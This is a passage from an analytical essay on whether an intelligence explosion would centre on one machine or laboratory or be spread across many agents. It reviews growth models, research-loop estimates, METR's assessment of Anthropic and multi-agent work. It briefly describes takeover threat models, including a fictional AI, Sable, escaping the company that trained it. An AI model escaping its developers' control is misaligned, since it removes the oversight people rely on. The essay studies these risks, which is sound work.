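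Chalmers had a similar aim but framed it in terms of successive generations of AI. He thought a powerful AI with the wrong values would be a disaster at any point in the series, even if it were merely indifferent to human beings. He recommended ensuring, as far as possible, that the "first generation" shares human values, and then relying on those systems to pass them on. He was not confident this would work. In a crisis, for example, a system might have to build a powerful successor too quickly to get its values right.

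Chalmers also questioned whether goals would persist. He leaned towards the view, which he associated with David Hume, that a system can have any goals, however rational it is. But if Immanuel Kant was right that some values are more rational than others, a sufficiently intelligent successor might reject the values it was given. People would then have less influence over the outcome, though the new values might be better.

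One of Chalmers's proposals makes sense mainly for a series of machines. People could build the first systems to be strongly averse to creating successors, study them, and build the next generation only if all seemed well. This would slow the explosion, but the plan would fail if a competing project left out the aversion, and Chalmers knew competition was likely. When he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power might then get it first.

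Chalmers also considered whether one machine would be enough to start an explosion that others didn't want. An explosion might be inevitable if the first AI above the human level greatly valued creating still greater AI, but if other such systems already existed, they might control it and prevent the explosion. Being first matters here because nobody else is yet strong enough to interfere, so the argument depends on the balance of power rather than on how intelligence grows.

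Suppose forty projects each build a superintelligence, and each superintelligence has an independent 90% chance of having good goals. The table shows what happens if researchers make one project completely safe. In the first row, that project finishes first.

| What decides the outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The first system alone | 90% chance of a good outcome | 100% |
| Any one bad system ruins everything | 1.5% chance | 1.6% |
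| Each system controls an equal share | 90% of resources well used, on average | 90.25% |

Work on a single system helps a great deal in the first row and very little in the others. Projects that used the same methods would tend to succeed or fail together, which would raise the 1.5%. A safety method that all forty projects adopted would help far more than one used in a single laboratory.

Institutions also become more useful when many systems have comparable strength. Chalmers cites Hanson's argument that AIs' obedience to the law matters more than whether they share human values. Chalmers replies that an AI much more powerful than people would have little incentive to obey their laws. This reply is strongest if one AI dominates, and weaker if other AIs have their own reasons to enforce the law, though the laws they enforce might not protect people.

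A broader explosion also brings other problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers AI that speeds up research in general, compressing a century of technological progress into a few years. It lists challenges including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races for resources in space, and digital beings that deserve moral consideration. Giving the first machine good goals might solve all of these if that machine ran the world. Otherwise people would have to deal with many of them separately and quickly.

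Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, kept the powerful single machine but gave up the aim of building it well. Soares is the president of MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. According to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*, the opening chapter discusses whether machines can become smarter than humans and whether intelligence has a practical ceiling. Neither question depends on the number of machines. The main thesis, however, is in the singular: if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. The book's long fictional example follows one AI, Sable, as it escapes from the company that trained it.

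Because the thesis is worded with "any" rather than Good's "first", it would hold equally if ten companies finished on the same day, provided that superintelligence from present methods is as deadly as the authors believe. They argue that developers grow an AI's preferences through training and cannot choose them precisely, and that people would lose a conflict with something much more intelligent. If they are right, winning the race would be in nobody's interest, and they don't need to show that one project would keep its lead over the others.

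Their remedy is an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. In 2010 Yudkowsky and his colleagues had mentioned calls to restrict such technologies, but thought a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it gave competitors. They proposed Friendly AI partly for that reason. By 2025 Yudkowsky considered a treaty more achievable than a safe superintelligence.

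## 2015 to 2026: growth models of automation and of AI doing AI research

Few economists besides Hanson had written about Good's argument before William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), in which he searched American economic statistics for signs of an explosion. He quoted Good's passage and, like Chalmers, ended the quotation at "need ever make". Later economists modelled Good's loop more directly, with AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Many of these models describe growth in the research capacity of one laboratory's computers, which are more than a single machine but much less than an economy.

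### Nordhaus's seven tests

Cheap computing alone does not make an economy grow fast, because people also need food, energy and buildings. Nordhaus argued that the outcome depends on how readily consumers and firms switch to information when it gets cheaper, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, spending shifts towards whatever computers can't make cheap, and progress in computing eventually stops mattering for growth. If it is above 1, spending shifts towards information and growth speeds up.

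In production, this shift can run away. Suppose that the number of workers is fixed and computers have taken over nearly all the work. Output Y is then roughly proportional to capital K, and each unit of capital becomes more productive at a steady rate h, so Y = ce^(ht)K for some constant c. If people invest a fraction s of output, capital grows at the rate

(1/K) dK/dt = sce^(ht)

which itself rises exponentially. Capital never becomes infinite at a finite date, but its growth rate has no upper limit. In a simulation with h at 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth went off the chart after about 70 years.

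Nordhaus assumed a value for h, much as Hanson had assumed a rate at which computers get cheaper, so no machine in Nordhaus's model designs a better one. Growth accelerates because computers help produce more computers.

He looked for seven signs of this process in American data.

| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards products that improve fast | In well-measured industries, the shift slowed consumption growth by up to 0.1 points a year | Negative |
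| Productivity growth accelerates | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by about half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | Relative to wages, their price fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Capital grew more slowly than output | Negative |
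| Information makes up more of the capital stock | Software rose from 0.7% to 1.6% between 1990 and 2012, while computers fell from 0.7% to 0.5% | Positive |
| Wage growth accelerates | It fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% from 2000 to 2013 | Negative |

Even the positive results put the singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20% a year, a long way off. In his simulation, growth passed that level when capital received about 80% of all income. If capital's share kept rising at its rate since 2000, it would reach 80% around 2100. By the test based on information capital, the singularity was more than a century away.

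Nordhaus also considered whether official statistics miss the benefits of digital products. Consumer spending on information technology was about 2.5% of GDP. As an upper limit, he supposed that the statistics understate productivity growth in these products by 10% a year, and calculated that this would make the error for the whole economy 0.025% a year. But 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, about a fifth of average productivity growth. An error of that size is significant, but it is still far too small to hide explosive growth.

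The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates several of these tests every month and adds others. In July 2026, two of its twelve indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

The strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock. Both had been rising for decades. The lab compares current values with the level of the trend in 2010, so an old trend can count as strong evidence merely by continuing. The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output. That ratio might rise at first if machines multiplied before they raised output much, but under full automation it would eventually fall because each unit of capital would produce more and more. Nordhaus's negative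 result on that test is therefore hard to interpret.

All these tests suit an account of growth across the whole economy. They could easily miss an intelligence explosion inside one laboratory, because its models might improve enormously before its sales visibly affected national statistics.

### Workers that money can buy

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. It defined explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a single year.

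Erdil and Besiroglu mainly argue that AI could restart the feedback between population and ideas in Kremer's history, since money can buy more AI workers. They use an estimate from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that each doubling of research effort in the United States eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, an increase of about 25%. Suppose that doubling everything money can buy, including AI workers, also multiplies output directly by 2^d. If d + 0.32 is more than 1, doubling these inputs eventually more than doubles output, and reinvesting that output produces hyperbolic growth.

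So d only has to exceed 0.68. A second set of identical factories and workers should produce as much as the first, which would make d equal to 1. Scarce land or energy could lower d.

Their next argument needs no new technology at all. Let c be the cost in dollars of the chips and electricity for an AI that does one person's work, and let s be the share of output that people invest. Using American figures for capital and labour, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that growth would pass 30% a year if

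c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

They put c at about $15,000, assuming software that needs no more computing than a human brain. People would then have to invest about 20% of output, which is normal for a rich country. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, c is $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produced. The conclusion is therefore very sensitive to how much computing the brain does, which nobody knows well, although chips were halving in price about every two and a half years.

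The last argument allows for a temporary burst of growth. If machines took over 90% of tasks, with moderate bottlenecks in the rest, output might rise a hundredfold. This assumes that machines could do practically unlimited amounts of the tasks they took over. Erdil and Besiroglu conceded that all the computing hardware of 2023 could run at most perhaps 100 million simulated workers.

They thought regulation, scarce resources, slow automation and difficulties in controlling AI were each unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Still, they gave only about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, partly because they were extending economic models far beyond the supporting data.

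In all three arguments the number of workers grows, and the workers could belong to anyone. One of the historical cases is also evidence that a leader could not keep its technology secret for long. England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from leaving and manufacturers from exporting machines, but smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad, and by the 1840s the government had given up. However, the leaks took decades, and a takeoff might last only months.

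### The exponent in the research loop

Models of AI doing AI research usually begin with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research adds to technology:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 because researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more effort, which Ord calls the "fishing-out effect". With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

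To apply the equation to AI, let A be the efficiency with which software uses computer chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the computing power available to run them, then

L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λA^(1−β) = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, that is, if the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

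Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.25. In the second, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.75, so r is 0.75. In both, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per year.

| Doubling of A | Time taken if r = 1.25 | Time taken if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 7.6 months | 9.1 months |
| 2 to 4 | 6.4 months | 10.8 months |
| 4 to 8 | 5.4 months | 12.8 months |
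| 8 to 16 | 4.5 months | 15.3 months |

With r at 1.25, efficiency reaches 16 times its starting level after two years and becomes infinite after four. It takes four years to reach that level with r at 0.75, and each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. A laboratory that had seen only the first doubling could hardly tell which case it was in.

Ord calls the result of this model a "labour explosion" because the laboratory gets more and more AI systems doing research while their ability stays the same, as in Solomonoff's community. He treats it as something of a lower limit, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

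### What researchers have estimated

Researchers often estimate the ratio λ/β, the number of doublings in efficiency that each doubling of research effort eventually brings. The loop accelerates if the ratio is above 1. The figure of 0.32 for the American economy would put the loop far below that threshold, but software has improved much more easily than the economy as a whole.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, collects several estimates of how much software efficiency improves with more research. The research group Epoch AI found between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research across several kinds of software. Davidson and a colleague, after various adjustments, estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Both ranges include 1, the threshold between the loop slowing down and speeding up,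 so either is possible. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill thought the two outcomes were about equally likely.

The historical estimates may also be too favourable, because AI systems doing research need chips for experiments as well as to run. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If every new idea needs a large experiment, running ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips would produce far less than ten times as much useful research.

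These estimates concern a laboratory in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the loop while people still do much of the work. They divided it into three links and multiplied their strengths together:

1. A 1% increase in research effort eventually raises the efficiency of algorithms by about 1%. They based this on evidence that both had roughly tripled each year.
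2. Better algorithms make models more capable. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for general AI ability.
3. More capable models add to research effort. This is the hardest link to measure.

The loop can sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes research about 15% more productive, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate a figure of about 9% for the period since coding agents appeared. That gives a combined strength of about 0.6, below the required 1. They thought the strength was rising, and most of the numbers are rough, so reaching 1 soon would be consistent with their model.

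Cunningham and colleagues also object to Good's word "unquestionably". In their models, progress could slow down even if machines could do all the research. A temporary spurt is also possible. Suppose that half the cost of running an AI model comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Making the first process free would only double the model's efficiency, however fast the improvement had been.

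### Software, chip designs and chip factories

The calculations so far hold the number and quality of chips fixed. Forethought adds two more loops, one through chip design and one through chip manufacturing. The probabilities in the table are for each loop by itself and leave out regulation and conflict.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
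|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI laboratories | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillion times |
| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | About a million times |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build new factories | 80% | About 100,000 times, using energy available on Earth |

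The paper gives the software and chip technology loops together a 75% chance of producing accelerating progress, and all three loops together about 90%. Chip production is the loop most likely to produce it alone, because robots that can build everything, including more robots, can double their number without any new ideas. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth faster than exponential.

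The three loops would also give power to different groups. An explosion that needed only software would probably begin in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If it also needed better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power, because they supply designs, machines or parts. If it needed many more chips, power would spread across a much larger industrial base. China and the Gulf states might then be heavily involved, since they have strong industry and looser regulation.

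This makes locality depend partly on an empirical question about software. A laboratory with enough chips could run the software loop on its own premises, much as Yudkowsky's seed AI would have rewritten itself on fixed hardware. To run the other loops, it would need factories and suppliers, which could sell to its rivals or raise their prices and take part of the gain.

Even an explosion in software alone might have several winners, because more than one company owns chips and good algorithms. In one scenario that the paper describes as fairly plausible, software first improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows, and later growth comes from chip technology and production. A single laboratory might lead the first stage and still depend on half the world's electronics industry for the second, unless it had used its early lead to gain control of that industry.

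### Growth that is faster than exponential and still finite

In the equation for the research loop, each improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to train a new model before that model can help with the next one, and Ord shows that this delay rules out the most extreme result.

If each generation lasts a year and adds A² to A, as before, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. The number of digits soon roughly doubles every year, but A stays finite because any period contains only a finite number of generations and each adds a finite amount. If A instead grew continuously at a rate of A² per year, it would become infinite after one year, when the version with yearly generations has just finished its first generation and reached 2.

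To reach infinity, the generations themselves must get shorter. The table gives the time in years at which each one finishes under three assumptions.

| Generation | A | Each takes one year | Each takes half as long as the last | The nth takes 1/n of a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 42 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 1,806 | 4 | 1.88 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 5 | 1.94 | 2.28 |

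If each generation takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations finish within two years, and A becomes infinite. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the generations also shrink toward zero, but their total length grows without bound, so A stays finite at every date. The first few rows look similar in both cases.

Ord proves that there is a vertical asymptote if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The gains need not be any particular size. If each generation took half as long as the one before, adding just 1 to A in each generation would be enough.

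He thinks generation times will probably reach some minimum. If each generation then improves A by a fixed percentage, growth settles into a fast exponential and later levels off as the room for improvement runs out. Even then, if training never took less than three months and each new model were ten times as efficient as the last, the trillionfold room for software improvement would be used up in three years.

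Ord warns that faster improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and one a few months behind, which makes a single winner more likely. In the sequence, if a rival follows the same path one year later, the leader is 3 times as capable as the rival after two years, 7 times after three, 43 times after four and 1,807 times after five. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same.

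This is a better argument for locality than speed alone, because it explains how a small lead could become a large one without a special discovery. But it assumes that the rival doesn't benefit from the leader's work. A rival that stole each new model within a month of its internal release would never be a full generation behind.

### Automating research or automating everything

Writers at Epoch AI argued in 2025 that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary work broadly, rather than from automating research. This could be right, given Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. At 0.32 doublings of productivity for each doubling of research, ten times as much research would eventually make the American economy only about twice as productive. Even without new ideas, ten times as many workers with ten times the capital would produce about ten times as much.

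The argument is strong as an account of where growth in output will come from. It is weaker against Good's loop, because a laboratory's research can accelerate even if the results are worth little to anyone else. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The loop needs only the narrow abilities. AI tends to improve fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and much of AI research consists of such tasks. Meanwhile, in a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

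Broad automation could fund the research loop. More capable models earn more money, which buys more chips and data, which make the models more capable again. In the equations Cunningham and colleagues use for this, output can be either a country's GDP or one AI firm's revenue. The same mathematics describes both economy-wide growth and a single company growing by reinvesting what its customers pay, so the model can't show which will happen.

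The letters in the research equation have the same ambiguity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes AI systems expanding the "effective R&D workforce", which then builds better AI systems. That workforce might belong to one laboratory, with C as its own chips and A as its private software, or it might include every AI researcher in the world, in which case the model assumes that they share their ideas.

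One can use the equation, in which research speed is proportional to C^λ, to estimate how much secrecy slows research. Suppose forty laboratories with equal numbers of chips start at the same level, and λ is 0.75. If they pooled their work, they would at first progress about 16 times as fast as each would alone. A laboratory that kept its own discoveries secret but learned everything the other thirty-nine discovered would do even better than the pool. But if all forty tried this, none could learn anything from the others. So secrecy helps a laboratory stay ahead only if others are less secretive, or if it already has a very large share of the chips.

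A laboratory's research labour is also hard to describe as one machine, because it includes people as well as thousands of copies of models running at once. The copies might count as one machine under Good's test of close communication, but the engineers would not count as part of it, since they read the copies' results at ordinary reading speed. Still, a laboratory's research labour is a much smaller unit than an economy, and one company can own all of it.

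### Measuring one laboratory

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models.

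METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

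METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, and if the causes simply add together, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance, instead of 1.9 times. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

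Some of these qualifications soon disappeared. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but omits the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction matters because much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where a narrow acceleration would show up first.

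Doubling the pace of research is good evidence that the research loop exists, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain its own acceleration, because a laboratory could double its speed once and then stay there. Testing this would require knowing whether research kept speeding up while staff and chips stayed fixed, and AI companies have been adding both. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

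An assessment of one company also can't establish whether that company is pulling ahead of its rivals, which may have sped up just as much. The best clue is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believed it knew things that its competitors didn't know and could use.

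## 2019 to 2026: the case that the explosion would be spread over many agents

A laboratory can automate its research without owning any machine that improves itself. Drexler (2019) based his account of AI's future on this point in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Others have since argued that general intelligence will first appear in groups of AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools and sometimes each other's help. These arguments can now be compared with at least one very large group, the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at once in 2026.

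### Research as a set of services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for writing about nanotechnology, quoted Good's line about machines that design better machines and agreed that the feedback could cause an intelligence explosion. He disputed the assumption that the feedback would run inside one AI system that transforms itself and acts in the world. His own argument has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up every human task, a little at a time.
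2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all of AI research, a little at a time.

The first step is a hypothesis, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on it. The conclusion also doesn't specify the speed, which depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. But none of the steps requires a system that changes itself. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building tests and designing chips, and a different program could do each one. Drexler wrote that in this picture "there is no locus of activity" that corresponds to self-improvement. Good's series of machines fits the picture fairly well, because it only requires machines to design other machines.

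Drexler expected AI to become a growing range of services, one of which would be the development of new services. A firm that wanted a better translation program would order one, test it and release it as a fixed product. The program itself would not need to be able to do AI research. Self-driving cars show why it can be better to improve a system from outside. A car that modified itself could learn only from its own trips, while a central service can learn from the millions of miles that all the cars drive in a day and then send every car the same upgrade.

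This is a good reason to doubt that self-modification will drive progress, but it also favours large producers, because the company with the most cars collects the most experience. Drexler accepted that fast progress based on private tools could open wide gaps between competitors and concentrate the strongest capabilities in a leader. His model therefore leaves open whether an intelligence explosion would be local, even though it doesn't include a self-modifying machine.

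He also warned against confusing enormous ability with dominance. Bostrom had used "superpower" to mean an ability that substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. If forty systems are equally superhuman at breaking into computers, none of them has that superpower.

Drexler wrongly expected costs to keep AI systems narrow, so that an efficient translation program would never plan a vehicle's route. Developers found that a single large language model could translate, write code and plan, and they now sell the same model for all these jobs. The services exist, but many of them have much more in common than Drexler expected.

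### A patchwork that nobody designed

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues took up Drexler's idea at Google DeepMind in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to perform any task that people routinely perform, and argued that it might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general.

Their example is a financial report. A coordinating agent assigns a second agent to find market news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends. The coordinator can then combine the results into a report that no member of the group could produce alone. People might also belong to such a group, for instance to do physical work.

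Tomašev and colleagues gave an economic reason to expect an explosion spread over many agents. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and other software sends each job to a suitable model. They also pointed out that individual agents were very uneven in ability and that most models could not manage software tasks longer than about three hours. This second reason has weakened, since the leading models of late 2026 can manage much longer tasks. The economic reason still applies wherever a cheap model does a routine job well enough.

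Tomašev and colleagues thought that general ability could appear suddenly in a patchwork of existing agents if someone introduced a better coordinator. Good had expected a similar jump once mechanical brains reached his "critical size". Developers might not notice the change, because they mostly test one model at a time. Tomašev and colleagues proposed tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for "intelligence cores", their term for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily.

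### The argument from earlier leaps

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) called the idea of a single vast mind "almost certainly wrong" and argued that every earlier leap in intelligence had been social. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on what others had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then allowed institutions to do things that none of their members fully understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing what they did for the economy.

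They expect the next leap to involve eight billion people and, eventually, trillions of AI agents. Intelligence would grow "like a city", a comparison Hanson also used in 2008.

The historical examples are real, but they involve humans, who could not make a bigger human, as Yudkowsky noted in 2002. AI developers, by contrast, have made much of their progress by building bigger models. As Evans and colleagues observe, language models' ability is social in origin because they learn from the accumulated writing of humanity, but this does not mean that their discoveries will be shared.

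A social leap can also put one group far ahead of others, as the human lead over chimpanzees shows. A company with a million cooperating agents might gain a similar lead over its competitors.

Evans and colleagues begin by saying that people have long heralded the singularity as "a single, titanic mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence". They cite Vinge's 1993 essay only for the word "singularity" and a 2005 book by Ray Kurzweil for the idea of such a mind, but a reader could easily conclude that Vinge predicted it too. His essay doesn't support that, since three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence ran through networks or enhanced people. His views also overlap a good deal with theirs. They describe agents that split into copies, divide a problem and recombine, and Vinge had described minds that copy and merge parts of themselves.

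Other recent authors have narrowed Vinge's idea more clearly. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes his 1983 prediction of "intelligences greater than our own", in the plural, but explains it as one AI improving its own design. *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) mentions his interest in amplifying human intelligence, but presents it as a way to reduce the risk, a conclusion Vinge did not reach.

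### Several voices in one model

Evans and colleagues also rely on an experiment, which two of them had worked on with other researchers, about what happens inside a single model. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied whether the long chains of thought that reasoning models write before answering resemble a conversation.

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged each chain of thought for signs of conversation. The table shows how much larger, in percentage points, the share of chains containing each behaviour was for each reasoning model than for its ordinary counterpart, after adjusting for chain length.

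| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Shifting to another perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | 19.1 | 34.4 |

These differences are large, and greater length does not explain them, but it is less clear that they reveal several participants. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers correlated closely with the true numbers (0.86). But those debates did have several speakers. A mathematician working alone might write "Wait, that can't be right" in a notebook, and the judge could count it as a conflict of perspectives.

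To test whether conversation helps, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller, eight-billion-parameter model. They found a feature that is active with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it while the model worked on arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they pushed the feature in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

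This is good evidence that the feature affects accuracy, but the evidence that conversation in general does so is weaker. Strengthening a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. The surprise feature also made the model check its results about six more times per puzzle, so part of the gain may come from checking, which doesn't require a second voice.

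In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on these puzzles, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and self-questioning and disagreement became more common in its output. They also trained some models on examples of dialogue before the reward training, and others on examples of a single voice. After 40 steps of reward training, the Qwen model that had seen dialogue reached 38% accuracy and the other reached 28%. The gap was larger for Llama models of similar size, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps. But a Qwen model with neither kind of preparation eventually caught up with the one that had seen dialogue, so for Qwen the dialogue mainly made learning faster.

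Evans and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. Kim and colleagues altered small models on fairly simple tasks, but used a statistical model of observed behaviour to explain the advantage of the large ones. They declined to say whether a chain of thought is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. In either case, all the voices come from one network with one owner, so the experiment has no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion would be local.

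### What a machine cannot learn from itself

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gave a different reason to expect intelligence to be distributed. Heylighen accepts that AI can make its own software more efficient, and compares the benefit to that of faster processors. But a system that only works on itself gets no new information about the outside world. It can correct mistakes and draw further conclusions from the data it has, but the gains keep shrinking. To learn more, it needs experiments, instruments and people. Heylighen therefore thinks the more likely development is a "Global Brain", a worldwide network in which people and AI exchange data and ideas.

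This objection is serious for a program that tries to learn everything by thinking, but less so for an explosion in AI research, because a laboratory can get new information about AI by running experiments on its own computers. Heylighen concedes that more computing greatly improves performance at coding and other well-structured problems, and much AI research consists of such problems.

The need for outside data also doesn't imply many independent minds. One company could collect that data through its own robots and laboratories, and from its customers' questions. Heylighen's argument works best against a machine cut off from the outside world.

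### Ten thousand agents on one problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents had settled a famous question by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 agents, running on an advanced model not available to the public, found the result under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

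The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figures for the work. The agents reached their result about 88 hours after the first one started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on this problem. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form a computer could check.

If all 10,000 agents worked on the problem throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second. A single agent at that speed would have needed a century to write as much. This is strong evidence that large groups are useful when agents can work in parallel. It is weak evidence about whether the agents needed different points of view, since they all ran on the same model.

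On the same assumption, each agent sent about 270 messages, or three an hour, and wrote some 48,000 tokens for every message. That looks more like researchers who work alone and send occasional reports than like parts of one brain. But the average doesn't account for the length of the messages, and a long one could convey a great deal of information.

The result was less clearly the work of a laboratory whose ideas were far ahead of everyone else's. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been doing closely related work. Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had learned of their approach and rushed to pursue it. OpenAI denies having seen their work. If OpenAI found the approach independently, outside researchers were level with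 it or close behind. If the idea leaked, it spread between rivals, as Hanson would have expected.

OpenAI may have had a lead because other companies could not rent its unreleased model. Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI spent on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work comes to $6.5 million, which many companies could afford.

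### Copies, owners and speed

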